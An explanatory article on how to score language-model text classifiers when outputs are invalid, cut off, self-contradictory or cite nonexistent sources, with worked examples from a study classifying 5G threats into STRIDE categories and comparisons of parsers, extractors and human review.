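# Scoring language-model classifiers whose outputs are invalid, cite invented references or contradict themselves

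## What classification scores count and what a language model returns

Text classification means sorting text into categories from a fixed list. An email program sorts messages into spam and not spam, a help desk sorts requests by topic, and a security team sorts descriptions of attacks by the kind of harm they cause. The established method is to train a model on examples that people have labelled. In a newer method, which needs no labelled examples, a developer puts the list of categories and the text into a prompt, and a large language model writes an answer. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) evaluated 41 freely downloadable models used this way in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, on tasks such as recognising that "Set an alarm for 7am" is a request to set an alarm.

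Researchers score conventional classifiers and language models with the same measures, chiefly accuracy and F1, which both require a list of labels. A language model returns text, and the label is often easy to find in it. Sometimes the text contains no usable label. In other cases the label is correct, but the text also includes an explanation that supports a different label or cites a document that does not exist.

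### The four counts behind every score

Suppose spam is the category of interest. A spam message that the filter marks as spam is a true positive (TP), and a legitimate message that it marks as spam is a false positive (FP). A spam message that it lets through is a false negative (FN), and a legitimate message that it lets through is a true negative (TN). scikit-learn's *Metrics and scoring*, a manual page for a widely used machine-learning library, gives the standard definitions, which for yes-or-no decisions come down to these counts:

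- Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right: (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN).
- Precision is the share of positive answers that are right: TP / (TP + FP).
- Recall is the share of actual positives that the classifier finds: TP / (TP + FN).
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which simplifies to 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

Accuracy can overstate a classifier's performance when one category is rare. Google's teaching material gives the example of a model that always answers "negative" when 1% of items are positive. The model is 99% accurate but useless, and its F1 is zero because it has no true positives. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average is, so perfect recall cannot fully make up for poor precision. The F1 formula does not include true negatives.

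In single-label classification each item belongs to exactly one category, but in multi-label classification it can belong to several. Evaluators usually treat a multi-label item as separate yes-or-no decisions, one per category, which makes the word "accuracy" ambiguous. The accuracy function in scikit-learn gives credit for a multi-label item only if the whole set of labels matches the reference set, while other evaluators count each decision separately. Counting decisions separately produces higher scores from the same answers, since a response with five of six decisions right gets five sixths of the credit instead of none.

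With more than two categories, an evaluator must also choose how to combine them. Micro averaging adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives across all categories and computes one F1 from the totals. Macro averaging computes an F1 for each category and takes the plain mean, so a category with three examples counts as much as one with three thousand. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, shows that micro F1 equals accuracy in single-label tasks. The two are equal because each mistake is a false positive for the category the classifier chose and a false negative for the one it missed. The name "macro F1" is used for two formulas. One averages the F1 scores of the categories, while the other averages precision and recall across categories and then takes the harmonic mean of those two averages. Opitz reports that the results can differ by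 as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so readers need to know which formula a paper used to interpret its macro F1.

### From text to label

All these definitions assume that every item has a predicted label, which a conventional classifier is designed to provide. Opitz defines a classifier as a function that maps each item to one of *n* classes, and tallies the results in a confusion matrix, a grid of predicted classes against true classes that has no cell for "no answer". The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains that the model computes a score for each allowed label, that the program picks the label with the highest score, and that two evaluators with the same predictions and the same metric will get the same accuracy.

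Some recent systems keep this property even when the categories change from one request to the next. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) compares trained classifiers and general-purpose language models with "decision models", which return a probability for each option the caller declares and write no text. These can still fail, but their failures are obvious. One model in the comparison rejected 800 requests because the list of 150 options was too long for it.

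When a language model answers in text, a program or model called a parser must turn the response into a label before it can be scored. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) describes two common designs. In the simpler one, the parser searches the response for the words that stand for each category. In the other, the prompt asks for a short record in JSON, a standard data format, and the parser reads the label from the relevant field. Ganesh and colleagues used a strict version of word matching. They cut each response off at 20 tokens (words or parts of words), converted it to lower case, removed articles and punctuation, and required an exact match with the reference label.

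Exact matching suits short labels but penalises ordinary ways of answering. "Madison" and "The capital is Madison" are different strings, as Raschka points out, but may answer the same question equally well. Some evaluators therefore use a second language model to interpret answers. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) does this for multiple-choice tests. The model under test writes a free-form answer, and the second model extracts the chosen option, under instructions not to solve the question or judge the answer. The evaluator then compares the extracted option with the correct one.

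A parser can return values that are not among the permitted labels. In *QVAC Genesis III* the extractor returns one of the *m* options, "NoAns" if the response has no final choice, or "Multi" if it has several. The parsers in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), which sort text into four news topics, return either a topic or "Unknown". F1 has no rule for these extra values, so the evaluator has to supply one, and the choice can change the score substantially. Rafe and Das count unreadable replies against the model, while other researchers remove them before computing the score. A published F1 for a language model therefore depends on the model, the prompt, the parser and that rule.

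### The STRIDE study

Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, ran into all of this in a small security task and documented it in unusual detail. Their draft, dated May 2026, compares general language models with models given extra training on telecommunications or cybersecurity text at classifying threats to 5G mobile networks. The models with extra training were not consistently better. The categories come from STRIDE, an acronym for six kinds of threat. Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework* defines them as spoofing (pretending to be someone or something else), tampering (changing data without authorisation), repudiation (not claiming responsibility for an action), information disclosure (seeing data without permission), denial of service (overwhelming the system) and elevation of privilege (having permissions one should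 not have).

The test set has six threats, among them eavesdropping on an internal network link and a rogue network component that poses as a genuine one. Each threat can belong to more than one of six categories, so the task is multi-label and involves 36 yes-or-no decisions. The reference labels, which come from an earlier survey of 5G threats, are "yes" in 14 of the 36 cases. The results can be compared with two simple baselines. A program that always said "no" would be right 61% of the time, and one that always said "yes" would have a precision of 39%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 56%.

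The reference labels can also be disputed. In an earlier study of the same six threats, *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security*, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2025) caution that the baseline classification may not be the only valid one.

Pourhanifeh and colleagues tested eight models, all built on Meta's Llama 3 family, with between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Four are general-purpose models, three have extra telecommunications training (their names end in "Tele-it"), and one has extra cybersecurity training. The researchers varied three things:

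- The prompt was either zero-shot, with instructions only, or few-shot, with four worked examples added.
- The five models that have a chat template, a fixed layout that marks where the user's message begins and ends, ran both with and without it. The three Tele-it models have none.
- The decoding was either greedy, where the model always takes the most probable next token and gives one fixed answer, or random sampling, with ten runs per threat.

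The study tests 26 set-ups under both kinds of decoding, for a total of 52 configurations. Twenty of the set-ups pair each of five models with four combinations of prompt and template, and the other six pair each of three models with two prompts.

The researchers prompted the model to list only the applicable categories, without explanation, and capped each response at 100 tokens. They collected one response per threat under greedy decoding and ten under sampling, for a total of 1,716, then read every response and assigned the labels by hand. They limited the test to six threats so that they could do this without an automated judge. Reading by hand rules out errors from a faulty parser, but the test is so small that a single yes-or-no decision changes accuracy by almost three percentage points.

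These are small models from an older generation. The general-purpose Llama models date from 2024, and their failure rates do not describe current frontier models, which are far larger and follow instructions far better. But small models are still in use, and Ganesh and colleagues, writing in July 2026, chose models of up to 9 billion parameters because practitioners deploy them where computing power and response time are limited. The study is useful here mainly because it fully documents one case of what happens to a score when some answers are missing.

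### An F1 of 75% from two threats

The highest F1 in the greedy results belongs to one of the smallest models, Llama-3.2-1B-Tele-it, with the few-shot prompt. Its counts are TP 3, FP 1, FN 1 and TN 7. Precision is 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%. Recall is also 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%. F1 is then

2 × 3 / (2 × 3 + 1 + 1) = 6 / 8 = 75%.

The next best configuration, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, reached 68.75%. The small model also had the highest accuracy in the table, at 83%.

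The four counts add up to 12, however, and the test has 36 decisions. The model gave usable outputs for only two of the six threats. Its responses to the other four were invalid outputs, meaning that no single permitted answer could be determined from them under the study's rules, and the researchers left them out of the calculation. Their chart of predictions shows where the 12 remaining decisions fall:

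| Threat | Spoofing | Tampering | Repudiation | Information disclosure | Denial of service | Elevation of privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation of a network component | FP | TN | TN | FN | TN | TN |
| "Bidding down" of security during a handover | TN | TP | TN | TP | TP | TN |

All three true positives come from one threat, a bidding-down attack carried out while a phone moves from one base station to another. In a bidding-down attack, the attacker forces a connection to use weaker security than the phone supports. The few-shot prompt contains a worked example of a bidding-down attack on a different part of the network, with the same three labels. The score is the same whether the model reasoned its way to the labels or copied them from the example. AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy had noticed the effect a year earlier with larger commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude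 3.7 Sonnet. Those models classified this threat mostly correctly except when they had neither examples nor web search, and the two researchers suggest that the similar example is one reason the few-shot prompt succeeded.

The reference label for the other threat, an impersonation attack, is debatable. The small model labelled the attack as spoofing, as did all five commercial models under every prompt in the earlier study. The reference label is information disclosure alone, because it describes the harm to the phone's user and not the trick played on the network. So the model's one false positive and one false negative both arise because the prompt does not specify whether to label the harm or the trick.

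The same two responses score quite differently under other conventions. The 75% is a micro average, which pools the counts of all six categories. The macro average is 44% under scikit-learn's default, which gives an F1 of zero to categories with only true negatives, here repudiation and elevation of privilege. The accuracy of 83% counts each decision separately; if the whole set of labels has to match, the model is right on one threat out of two, or 50%. None of these figures includes the four threats without a usable answer. To account for such outputs, Pourhanifeh and colleagues used as their main measure a penalised F1, which falls as the share of invalid outputs rises.

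A usable label does not show that the rest of the response is sound. In one response reproduced in the study, the model listed three STRIDE categories in plain words and then appealed to a European telecommunications standard that the researchers could not find. The F1 score for those labels would be the same if the standard were real or if the model had cited nothing. Anyone who relies on such a classifier has to check separately whether each item received a usable answer, whether the explanation supports that answer, and whether the cited sources exist.

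## Which outputs count as invalid

A response is valid if it yields a single permitted answer, but researchers use different rules to decide this, and their choice can greatly change how many responses count as invalid. In *FLARE*, Madhavan, Antonie and Scott (2025) asked GPT-4 Turbo to sort 900 texts about elections into six kinds of manipulation. They required answers in the form "label: explanation" and recorded a failure when none of six attempts at a text had that form. With a zero-shot prompt, 1.4% of the texts failed, compared with 52.9% with a few-shot prompt. Of the 476 few-shot failures, 337 were parsing errors, a class that includes answers such as "Classification: Conspiracy", where the only fault is the extra word before a permitted label. Accepting answers with that extra word would have lowered the failure rate.

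### The STRIDE study's rules

Pourhanifeh and colleagues used a looser standard in the STRIDE study. They accepted a response if it contained a clear STRIDE label and nothing else in it put that label in doubt. The table gives an invented example of each kind of output they treated as invalid. In every row, the threat is an attacker who secretly reads traffic on a network link, so the expected answer is information disclosure.

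| Category | Invented response | Why it yields no answer |
|---|---|---|
| No usable label | "This attack is a serious risk for mobile operators." | It describes the threat and names no category. |
| Label-space violation | "Category: Eavesdropping" | Eavesdropping is not one of the six categories. |
| Conflicting classification | "Information disclosure. Final categories: Spoofing, Tampering." | It gives two different answers. |
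| Missing output | A blank response, or "None" | It contains no category. |
| Partial output | "Information disclosure, Elev" | It stops before the list is complete. |
| Malformed output | "}} ## ]] ##" | It contains only symbols. |
| Code without a label | "def classify(threat): return stride[threat]" | It is a program that nobody has run. |
| Label–explanation contradiction | "Tampering. The attacker reads the traffic but changes nothing." | The explanation argues for a different category. |

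The prompt asked for categories only, but the researchers accepted responses that added an explanation, as long as the explanation agreed with the label. They also accepted responses that included program code or an invented reference alongside a clear label. The response that cited an untraceable telecommunications standard counted as valid because it was still clear which categories the model chose.

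The rule on contradictions is harder to defend. Pourhanifeh and colleagues reasoned that a contradictory explanation makes the intended classification unclear. But the label in such a response is still legible, and most automatic parsers would accept it. The rule also penalises models that explain their labels, because a model that writes only labels can never contradict itself. A reviewer can avoid the problem by recording contradictions as a separate type of invalid output, so that readers can recalculate the scores without them, although measuring contradictions reliably is a separate task.

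Under greedy decoding, 16 of the study's 156 outputs were invalid. The five models that have a chat template produced 2 invalid outputs out of 60 with the template and 9 out of 60 without it. The other 5 came from the smallest telecommunications model, which has no template. Pourhanifeh and colleagues report these rates for each configuration but do not count the outputs in each category, so the most common kind of failure is unknown.

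Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) give a rough breakdown for a different task, simple arithmetic, in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* They tested 53 models and checked their parser by hand on 500 responses, finding that it failed on 1.3%. They attribute 47% of the failures to several contradictory answers, 31% to answers buried in thousands of tokens without a clear marker, and 22% to faults such as endless repetition of one character. These percentages are doubtful, since 1.3% of 500 is only six or seven responses and no split of six or seven gives these figures.

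Srivastava and colleagues describe all of these failures as faults of the models. That description fits contradictory answers and endless repetition. But if a reviewer finds one clear answer in a very long response, the output is valid and the parser has made a mistake.

Label-space violations also need separating from ordinary wrong answers. Volkanovska, in *A Study of Errors in the Output of Large Language Models*, offers a clear scheme for this in named-entity recognition, where a model marks terms in a text and gives each one a category. The scheme treats the marked term and the category as two separate questions:

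- "Sources of confusion" are genuine terms with the wrong category from the permitted list.
- "Possible candidates" have a permitted category, but the reference data does not mark the term.
- "New categories" are genuine terms with a category that is not on the list.
- "Pure noise" has neither a genuine term nor a permitted category.

Ordinary metrics already count sources of confusion and possible candidates as mistakes. Only new categories and pure noise resemble label-space violations, and these were rare and came mostly from the smaller models. On a biodiversity dataset, the two larger models produced 4 invalid categories, while the two smaller ones attached more than 15 invalid categories to 56 invalid terms. Similarly, in a STRIDE evaluation, labeling an eavesdropping attack "Tampering" is a wrong answer and belongs in the F1 score, while labeling it "Eavesdropping", which is not a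 STRIDE category, belongs in the invalid-output rate.

### A procedure for each response

A reviewer can apply the following steps in order and stop at the first one that settles the case.

1. Check that a response arrived. If the request ended in a timeout or a server error, record an infrastructure failure and send the request again.
2. Look for permitted labels, including the variants on a list written in advance.
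3. If there is no label, check whether the model refused the task or stated that it could not determine the answer. Record a refusal or an abstention.
4. If there is no label, refusal or abstention, record an invalid output and its type: no usable label, label-space violation, missing, partial, malformed, or code without a label.
5. If there is a label but the text stops before the answer is complete, record a partial output and note whether the token limit caused it.
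6. If the response gives more than one answer, apply the rule on self-correction. If that rule does not select one answer, record a conflicting classification.
7. If there is an explanation, compare it with the label. If it argues for a different label, record a label–explanation contradiction.
8. Otherwise record the output as valid and copy down its labels. Flag any references for a separate check.

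The fixed order matters because one response can have several faults. In the STRIDE study, one model's response was "2, 3, 4, 5, 6", followed by an explanation that, among other things, called spoofing a denial-of-service threat. Two reviewers might agree that this response is invalid but assign it different fault types. With a fixed order, they will usually choose the same type, and they can note the other faults as well.

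### Labels that are almost right

The reviewer needs a rule for synonyms and spelling variants. Volkanovska counted every misspelling as an error, including "climate-impats" for "climate-impacts". Some labels in that study looked correct but mixed Latin and Cyrillic letters, so a computer would treat them as different words.

Survey researchers who use language models to answer questionnaires also have to decide which outputs are invalid. In *An Evaluation of Classifiers for Mapping Generative LLM Responses to Answer Options*, Stroligo, Shamray and colleagues (2026) call a response valid if it contains exactly one of the offered options. They divide invalid responses into "not present", where no option appears, and "inconclusive", where several options appear or parts of different options are mixed. For the option "3. sometimes", they accept "sometimes 3." but reject "1. sometimes", because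 the number 1 belongs to "never or seldom". They acknowledge that a bare "(3)" could reasonably count as a match or a mismatch.

Bare numbers also cause trouble in the STRIDE study. The prompt numbers the categories from 1 to 6, so "2, 3, 4, 5, 6" unambiguously identifies five of them, yet Pourhanifeh and colleagues describe these labels as malformed. That response was invalid anyway because its explanation was contradictory. If a model answered with only the number 4, it would be sensible to accept the answer because the prompt supplied the number.

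A workable rule is that the reviewer may correct how a label is written but may not do the classification. "DoS" is an abbreviation of denial of service, and "privilege escalation" is another name for elevation of privilege, so both can go on the list of accepted variants. So can a misspelling that resembles only one label. "Eavesdropping" cannot, because the reviewer would have to judge what harm eavesdropping does, which is the model's task. If an answer in a multi-label task mixes permitted and unpermitted labels, as in "Information disclosure, eavesdropping", it is safest to treat the whole answer as a label-space violation, because deleting the extra label would produce an answer the model did not give.

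Some systems pass the label straight to another program that accepts only the exact wording. For these systems, the evaluator can separately count valid answers that are in the wrong format. "Classification: Conspiracy" would be included in that count and still receive credit for its label.

### Second thoughts, "none" and cut-off answers

Scoring rules differ on whether a response is valid when the model corrects itself. Under their STRIDE rules, Pourhanifeh and colleagues treat a response as invalid if the model gives one set of labels and then revises it, so "Spoofing. Correction: information disclosure" would be invalid. Srivastava and colleagues told models to put the final answer to an arithmetic problem in a marked box, and their parser takes the last box in the response, so an equivalent correction would be valid.

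Accepting the later answer is reasonable when the model clearly withdraws the earlier one, because a human reader would have no doubt about the result. This rule is also more practical for reasoning models, which write out their working and often change their answer before they finish. If the prompt specifies a place for the final answer, such as the last line, only the text there should count. If it doesn't, and the model doesn't clearly withdraw the earlier list, two different lists are a conflicting classification. Several labels in a single list conflict only if the task is single-label.

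"None" is a valid answer in a multi-label task if an item may belong to no category, because it then means "no" to every category. The STRIDE prompt states that each threat belongs to one or more categories, so Pourhanifeh and colleagues count "none" as a missing output. Under their rules, a model that always answered "none" would have an invalid-output rate of 100%. If "none" were valid, the same model would match the 61% accuracy of a program that always answers "no". Prompts should therefore state whether "none" is allowed. "None" also differs from an abstention such as "I cannot tell", which makes no claim about the threat.

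An evaluator can also cause partial outputs by setting a low token limit. The STRIDE study's limit of 100 tokens is ample for a model that follows the instruction to list only categories, even if it lists all six, but a model that explains before it answers might reach it. On Srivastava and colleagues' arithmetic tasks, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used about 6,000 tokens per response when unrestricted, and its accuracy fell from 72% to 53% under a limit of 1,024 tokens. It used much of that allowance to restate the problem and list methods.

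The reviewer should accept a cut-off response if the answer is complete and only the explanation is missing. An answer that breaks off in the middle of a list is invalid, even if the first labels are legible, because scoring would treat every label the model had not yet written as a "no". If the output limit cuts off more than a few responses, the evaluator should raise it and rerun the test for all the models being compared. A higher limit gives a long-winded model room to reach its answer, though a model that repeats one character endlessly will still fail. If the finished product must run under the lower limit for reasons of speed or cost, the cut-off answers are real failures of that set-up, and the evaluator should report the limit alongside the invalid-output rate.

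### Failures outside the model

A timeout, a dropped connection or a rejected request leaves the evaluator with no output to judge. These failures should not count in the numerator or the denominator of the invalid-output rate. The evaluator should retry the request and, if it keeps failing, report the item as unprocessed, since omitting it silently would hide a problem that users may also encounter. When a blank response arrives normally, however, the model or the system around it has finished and returned nothing, so the evaluator records a missing output.

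Safety filters make this distinction less obvious, because a provider may block a text before the model answers. Madhavan and colleagues received only "No response" for 13 texts, and they suggest that the usual reasons are safety filters or the model's limits. Each of these texts failed all 18 attempts, six with each of the three prompts tested. Random connection faults would not affect the same texts so consistently. Repeating the request is therefore a useful test, because a timeout usually clears while a block persists. The evaluator should count a confirmed block as a refusal by the system. Blocked texts are also unlikely to be a random sample. The study's example is an inflammatory post about street violence, and a manipulation detector that skips such posts misses some of the material it is meant to find.

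### Abstention and refusal

Abstentions and refusals need their own counts, even though they yield no label and so literally meet the definition of an invalid output. Their meaning is clear, and they call for different responses. When a model abstains ("The description is too short to classify"), a person can supply more information or decide the case. When a model refuses ("I cannot help with attacks on networks"), more information about the threat may not help, and the developer has to change the prompt, the model or the terms of access. Invalid outputs point to a problem with the instructions, the format or the model's basic ability. All three count toward the total number of outputs, but only invalid outputs belong in the numerator of the invalid-output rate.

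Existing schemes often merge these groups. Stroligo and colleagues place "As an AI language model, I cannot help with that" under "not present", together with irrelevant text. Madhavan and colleagues put 9 cases in a category called "incomplete input". In their example, the model received a fragment of a message and responded that there was not enough information to apply a label. They treat this as a failure because the model did not ask for the complete text, but in a deployed classifier that response might be the best available.

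Merging the groups also rewards guessing. Suppose two models are equally unsure about a threat. One outputs that it is unsure, and the evaluator counts an invalid output. The other picks a category at random and is sometimes right, so it will tend to score higher, although its wrong guesses are silent errors, which reach the user without any warning. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, makes the same argument about knowledge tests, where scoring without a penalty for wrong answers favors models that attempt every question and gives developers a reason to build them.

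Pourhanifeh and colleagues saw no abstentions in the STRIDE study. They connect this with earlier findings that language models have difficulty recognising the limits of their knowledge. The prompt is probably part of the explanation, because it offered no option such as "cannot determine". A model could abstain only by not following the instruction to list categories.

Current models do abstain, though some do so far more than others. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes a test called AA-Omniscience, which has 3,000 factual questions and scores accuracy separately from what the firm calls the hallucination rate. This rate is the share of guesses among the questions that a model fails to answer correctly; on the rest it declines to answer. The firm published these results in the autumn of 2026:

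| Model | Published | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 59% |

The October and November figures come from two Artificial Analysis articles, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) respectively. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and guessed wrongly on 11% of the rest. Out of 100 questions, it therefore got about 58 right, guessed wrongly on about 5 and declined about 37. A single accuracy figure would combine the 5 and the 37, although only the wrong guesses would mislead a user.

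The rate can also change sharply between releases. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that it had fallen from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, and it rose again with the next version of Astra. A low rate does not by itself show that a model is good, because a model that declined every question would score 0%.

These are open-ended factual questions, and the rates may not carry over to classification. Artificial Analysis also runs fixed-option tests, some of which let the model decline, and again reports accuracy and avoidance of guessing separately. Evaluators of a classifier can do the same by adding "cannot determine" to the prompt as a permitted response and counting how often the model uses it.

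### Written rules and a second reviewer

The evaluator should write the rules down before scoring begins and test a draft on a few dozen responses outside the test set to find gaps. If a new kind of case turns up later, the evaluator can add a rule but must also apply it to the responses already judged. Reviewers should not see the reference labels or the model's name when judging validity. A reviewer who knows that the correct label is "information disclosure", for example, may read a vague response more generously if it seems to point to that label.

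Two people should judge each response independently. The STRIDE researchers report no measure of agreement on their hand-assigned labels. Each greedy configuration has six outputs, so reclassifying one as valid or invalid changes the invalid-output rate by almost 17 percentage points. For one configuration of the cybersecurity model, one invalid output reduced an F1 of 59% to a penalised F1 of 49%.

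The percentage of cases on which two reviewers agree is a poor measure when most outputs are valid, because they would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of responses on which the reviewers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each category. Suppose two reviewers judge 100 responses. They agree that 90 are valid and 4 are invalid, and each marks as invalid 3 responses that the other considers valid. Their raw agreement is 94%. Each reviewer has called 93 responses valid and 7 invalid, so p_e is 0.93² + 0.07², or about 0.87. Kappa is then (0.94 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.54, which is only moderate. Of the 10 responses that at least one reviewer called invalid, both called 4 invalid.

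A third person can settle the disagreements, or the two reviewers can discuss them and record the reason for each decision. Discarding the disputed responses is worse, because it removes the difficult cases that the rules are for. Stroligo and colleagues discarded fewer than 10% of their items this way. For one set of science questions, they collected 500 answers and discarded 19. Of the 481 they kept, 14 (about 3%) were invalid. If most of the discarded answers were also invalid, the true rate was about twice the published one.

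## How to extract labels without creating false failures

Written rules determine which responses are valid, but most tests produce too many responses for people to read, so a parser has to apply the rules, and it sometimes makes mistakes. The measured invalid-output rate therefore includes both responses in which the model gave no usable answer and responses in which the parser missed a usable one.

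Let *r* be the true share of invalid outputs, *f* the share of valid outputs that the parser rejects, and *a* the share of invalid outputs in which it finds a label anyway. Then

measured invalid-output rate = r(1 − a) + (1 − r)f

Suppose 2% of a model's outputs are invalid, and the parser rejects 5% of the valid ones and finds a label in half of the invalid ones. The measured rate of invalid outputs is 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.05, or 5.9%. That is almost three times the true rate, and about five in six of the reported failures are valid outputs that the parser rejected.

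This formula also doesn't account for cases where the parser extracts a valid label that the model didn't give. If the model answers "information disclosure" and the parser reads "tampering", the output still counts as valid, so the invalid-output rate stays the same but F1 is wrong.

### One clear answer, four readings

Take again the attacker who secretly reads traffic on a network link. The prompt asks for one STRIDE category and nothing else, and a model returns this invented response: "This may look like tampering, but the attacker changes nothing. It is information disclosure." A human reader would have no doubt about the answer. Four simple parsers would treat it differently:

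| Parser's rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only a response that consists of a permitted label | Invalid output | A false failure |
| Take the first permitted label | Tampering | Wrong: the model dismissed this label |
| Take every permitted label | Tampering, information disclosure | One right label and one false positive |
| Take the last permitted label | Information disclosure | Right, but wrong if the two sentences swap places |

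The strict parser's mistake raises the invalid-output rate, so someone may notice it and investigate. When the parser that takes the first label makes a mistake, it is harder to find because it looks like an ordinary wrong answer by the model.

### Exact matching and patterns

In *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?*, Chen and Li (2026) used exact matching on 470,400 responses from two models with 8 billion parameters. The task was to classify evidence as supporting a claim, refuting it or leaving it open. The prompt specified a one-letter code or the exact label, and they accepted extra spaces around it but nothing else, not even a full stop. They also capped each response at 16 tokens, which left little room for explanation. Exact matching suits a set-up like this. It almost never assigns a label that the model did not give as its answer, so nearly all its errors are false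 rejections.

A regular expression, or regex, is a pattern that describes a stretch of text, such as the words "final answer", a colon and one of the six category names. Evaluators usually try several patterns in order, starting with the most specific:

1. Look in the place that the prompt reserves for the answer, such as a marked box or the last line.
2. Look for an explicit statement, such as "the category is" followed by a permitted label.
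3. Accept a label elsewhere only if the response contains no other permitted label.
4. Otherwise return no label.

The third step is risky because a response such as "This is not tampering" contains exactly one permitted label, but negates it. A cautious evaluator would skip this step or send the responses that reach it to a person.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models as judges of other models' writing. For each pair of texts, the judge had to choose A, B or a tie on five criteria, such as relevance and truthfulness. The parser accepts "Response A" as "A". It also accepts "A/B/Tie: B", where the judge has copied the list of options from the prompt and then chosen one. It rejects "A/B/Tie" with no choice after it, as well as conflicting choices, and it never infers a choice from free text. The researchers refined these rules by reading outputs, which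 is probably the only way to discover that models copy the option list.

Patterns can also go wrong in ways that are hard to foresee. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) uses a series of patterns to extract answers to multiple-choice questions. As printed, the first pattern captures the letter after the word "answer" and a colon or space. Given "The answer is B", it would capture the "i" of "is", and I is a permitted option on one of the paper's tests. The error probably did little harm, because a language model also extracted an answer from each response, and that answer took precedence.

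### A language model as extractor

A language model can extract the label from a response. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, each question and response and told it to return the chosen letter or "NONE". Their instructions cover several cases that simple patterns get wrong. The extractor should accept an option if the response states its text without its letter, return "NONE" for a ranked list of options, and ignore letters that appear only in an explanation of why an option is wrong. An extractor that follows the last instruction would read the invented response above correctly.

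The extractor should not have access to the correct answer. Many evaluators give a judge model the correct answer and have it check whether the response matches. This is convenient for open-ended questions but poorly suited to classification. A verdict of "wrong" doesn't identify the label the classifier gave, which evaluators need to count false positives for each category. A judge with access to the answer may also interpret a vague response too generously, as a human reviewer might.

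A small language model can score outputs less accurately than pattern matching. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of scoring the outputs of 36 models on 15 tests. The reference verdicts came from a large language model, which agreed with human readers on 97.5% of 3,212 annotations. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, pattern matching agreed with the reference verdicts 88.1% of the time. A Qwen-3 model with 14 billion parameters agreed 98.6% of the time, and one with 0.6 billion agreed 50.2% of the time. These models were judging answers, and extracting labels may be easier, but an evaluator should still test any extractor before relying on it.

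Some evaluators keep patterns as a backup in case the extractor fails to run, but a pattern should not overrule a "NONE". The extractor may have been right that the response contains no answer, and a permissive pattern will often find a letter somewhere. Wang and colleagues allow this override in one part of their pipeline description and rule it out in another.

Manual review is the slowest method but usually the most accurate if the readers follow written rules. STRIDE relied on it throughout. In a larger test, people can read the responses that the automatic steps reject and a sample of the accepted ones.

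### How much the parser can change the results

The most extreme case comes from *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), which introduces BenchHub, a collection of 54 existing tests. The researchers ran 15 open-weight models on questions in English and Korean, and asked them to put the final answer in a marked box. For Gemma-3-4B-It, a small Google model, they report that extraction failed on 97.99% of Korean responses and 13.33% of English ones. After they improved the extraction patterns for Korean and rescored the responses, Gemma's failure rate in Korean fell to 1.14%. The rate for Olmo-3-1025-7B, another small model, fell from 66.77% to 14.81%.

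The 97.99% appears to measure only format. A separate breakdown shows that 2.01% of Gemma's Korean responses contained a box, so exactly 97.99% did not. The figures for the other two models with published before-and-after results match in the same way. The breakdown also shows that the original patterns had already found an answer in 54.60% of Gemma's responses, which left about 43% unread. If the improved patterns read the responses correctly, nearly all of Gemma's responses gave an answer without using the box.

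The ranking of the models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.99 between the old and new orders. But a correlation this high still allows changes that would matter to someone choosing between closely ranked models. Among 15 models, for example, one could climb two places and push two others down by one, and the correlation would still round to 0.99.

*EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a technical report on a European language model, contains a clear reversal. To check their scoring method, the researchers gave three other models 100 questions from each of four tests and told them to end with "the answer is X". A human annotator marked whether each of the 1,200 responses matched the correct answer. The table shows the percentage correct on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

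| Test | Model | Scored by patterns | Scored by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama-3.3-70B | 84 | 89 |
| MMLU | Qwen-3-32B | 79 | 85 |
| MMLU | Gemma-3-27B | 80 | 80 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.3-70B | 57 | 92 |
| GSM8K | Qwen-3-32B | 59 | 90 |
| GSM8K | Gemma-3-27B | 82 | 93 |

On MMLU, Gemma scores one point above Qwen under pattern matching but five points below it under human scoring. On GSM8K, Gemma's lead over Llama shrinks from 25 points under pattern matching to one under human scoring. The researchers attribute the reversal largely to Gemma following the requested format more closely. A hundred questions are too few to establish which model is better, but both methods scored the same responses, so the change in ranking comes from the scoring. The researchers also tried a panel of three judge models, whose score was within two points of the human score in all 12 comparisons.

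Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues separate two stages at which patterns lose correct answers: the program may find no answer, or it may find one but fail to match it with the reference. On open-form mathematics, their patterns found no answer in more than 60% of responses from Llama-3 70B and about 20% of those from Qwen-3 32B. Accuracy fell by less, 29.0 and 2.6 points respectively, because many of the responses in which the patterns found no answer were also wrong.

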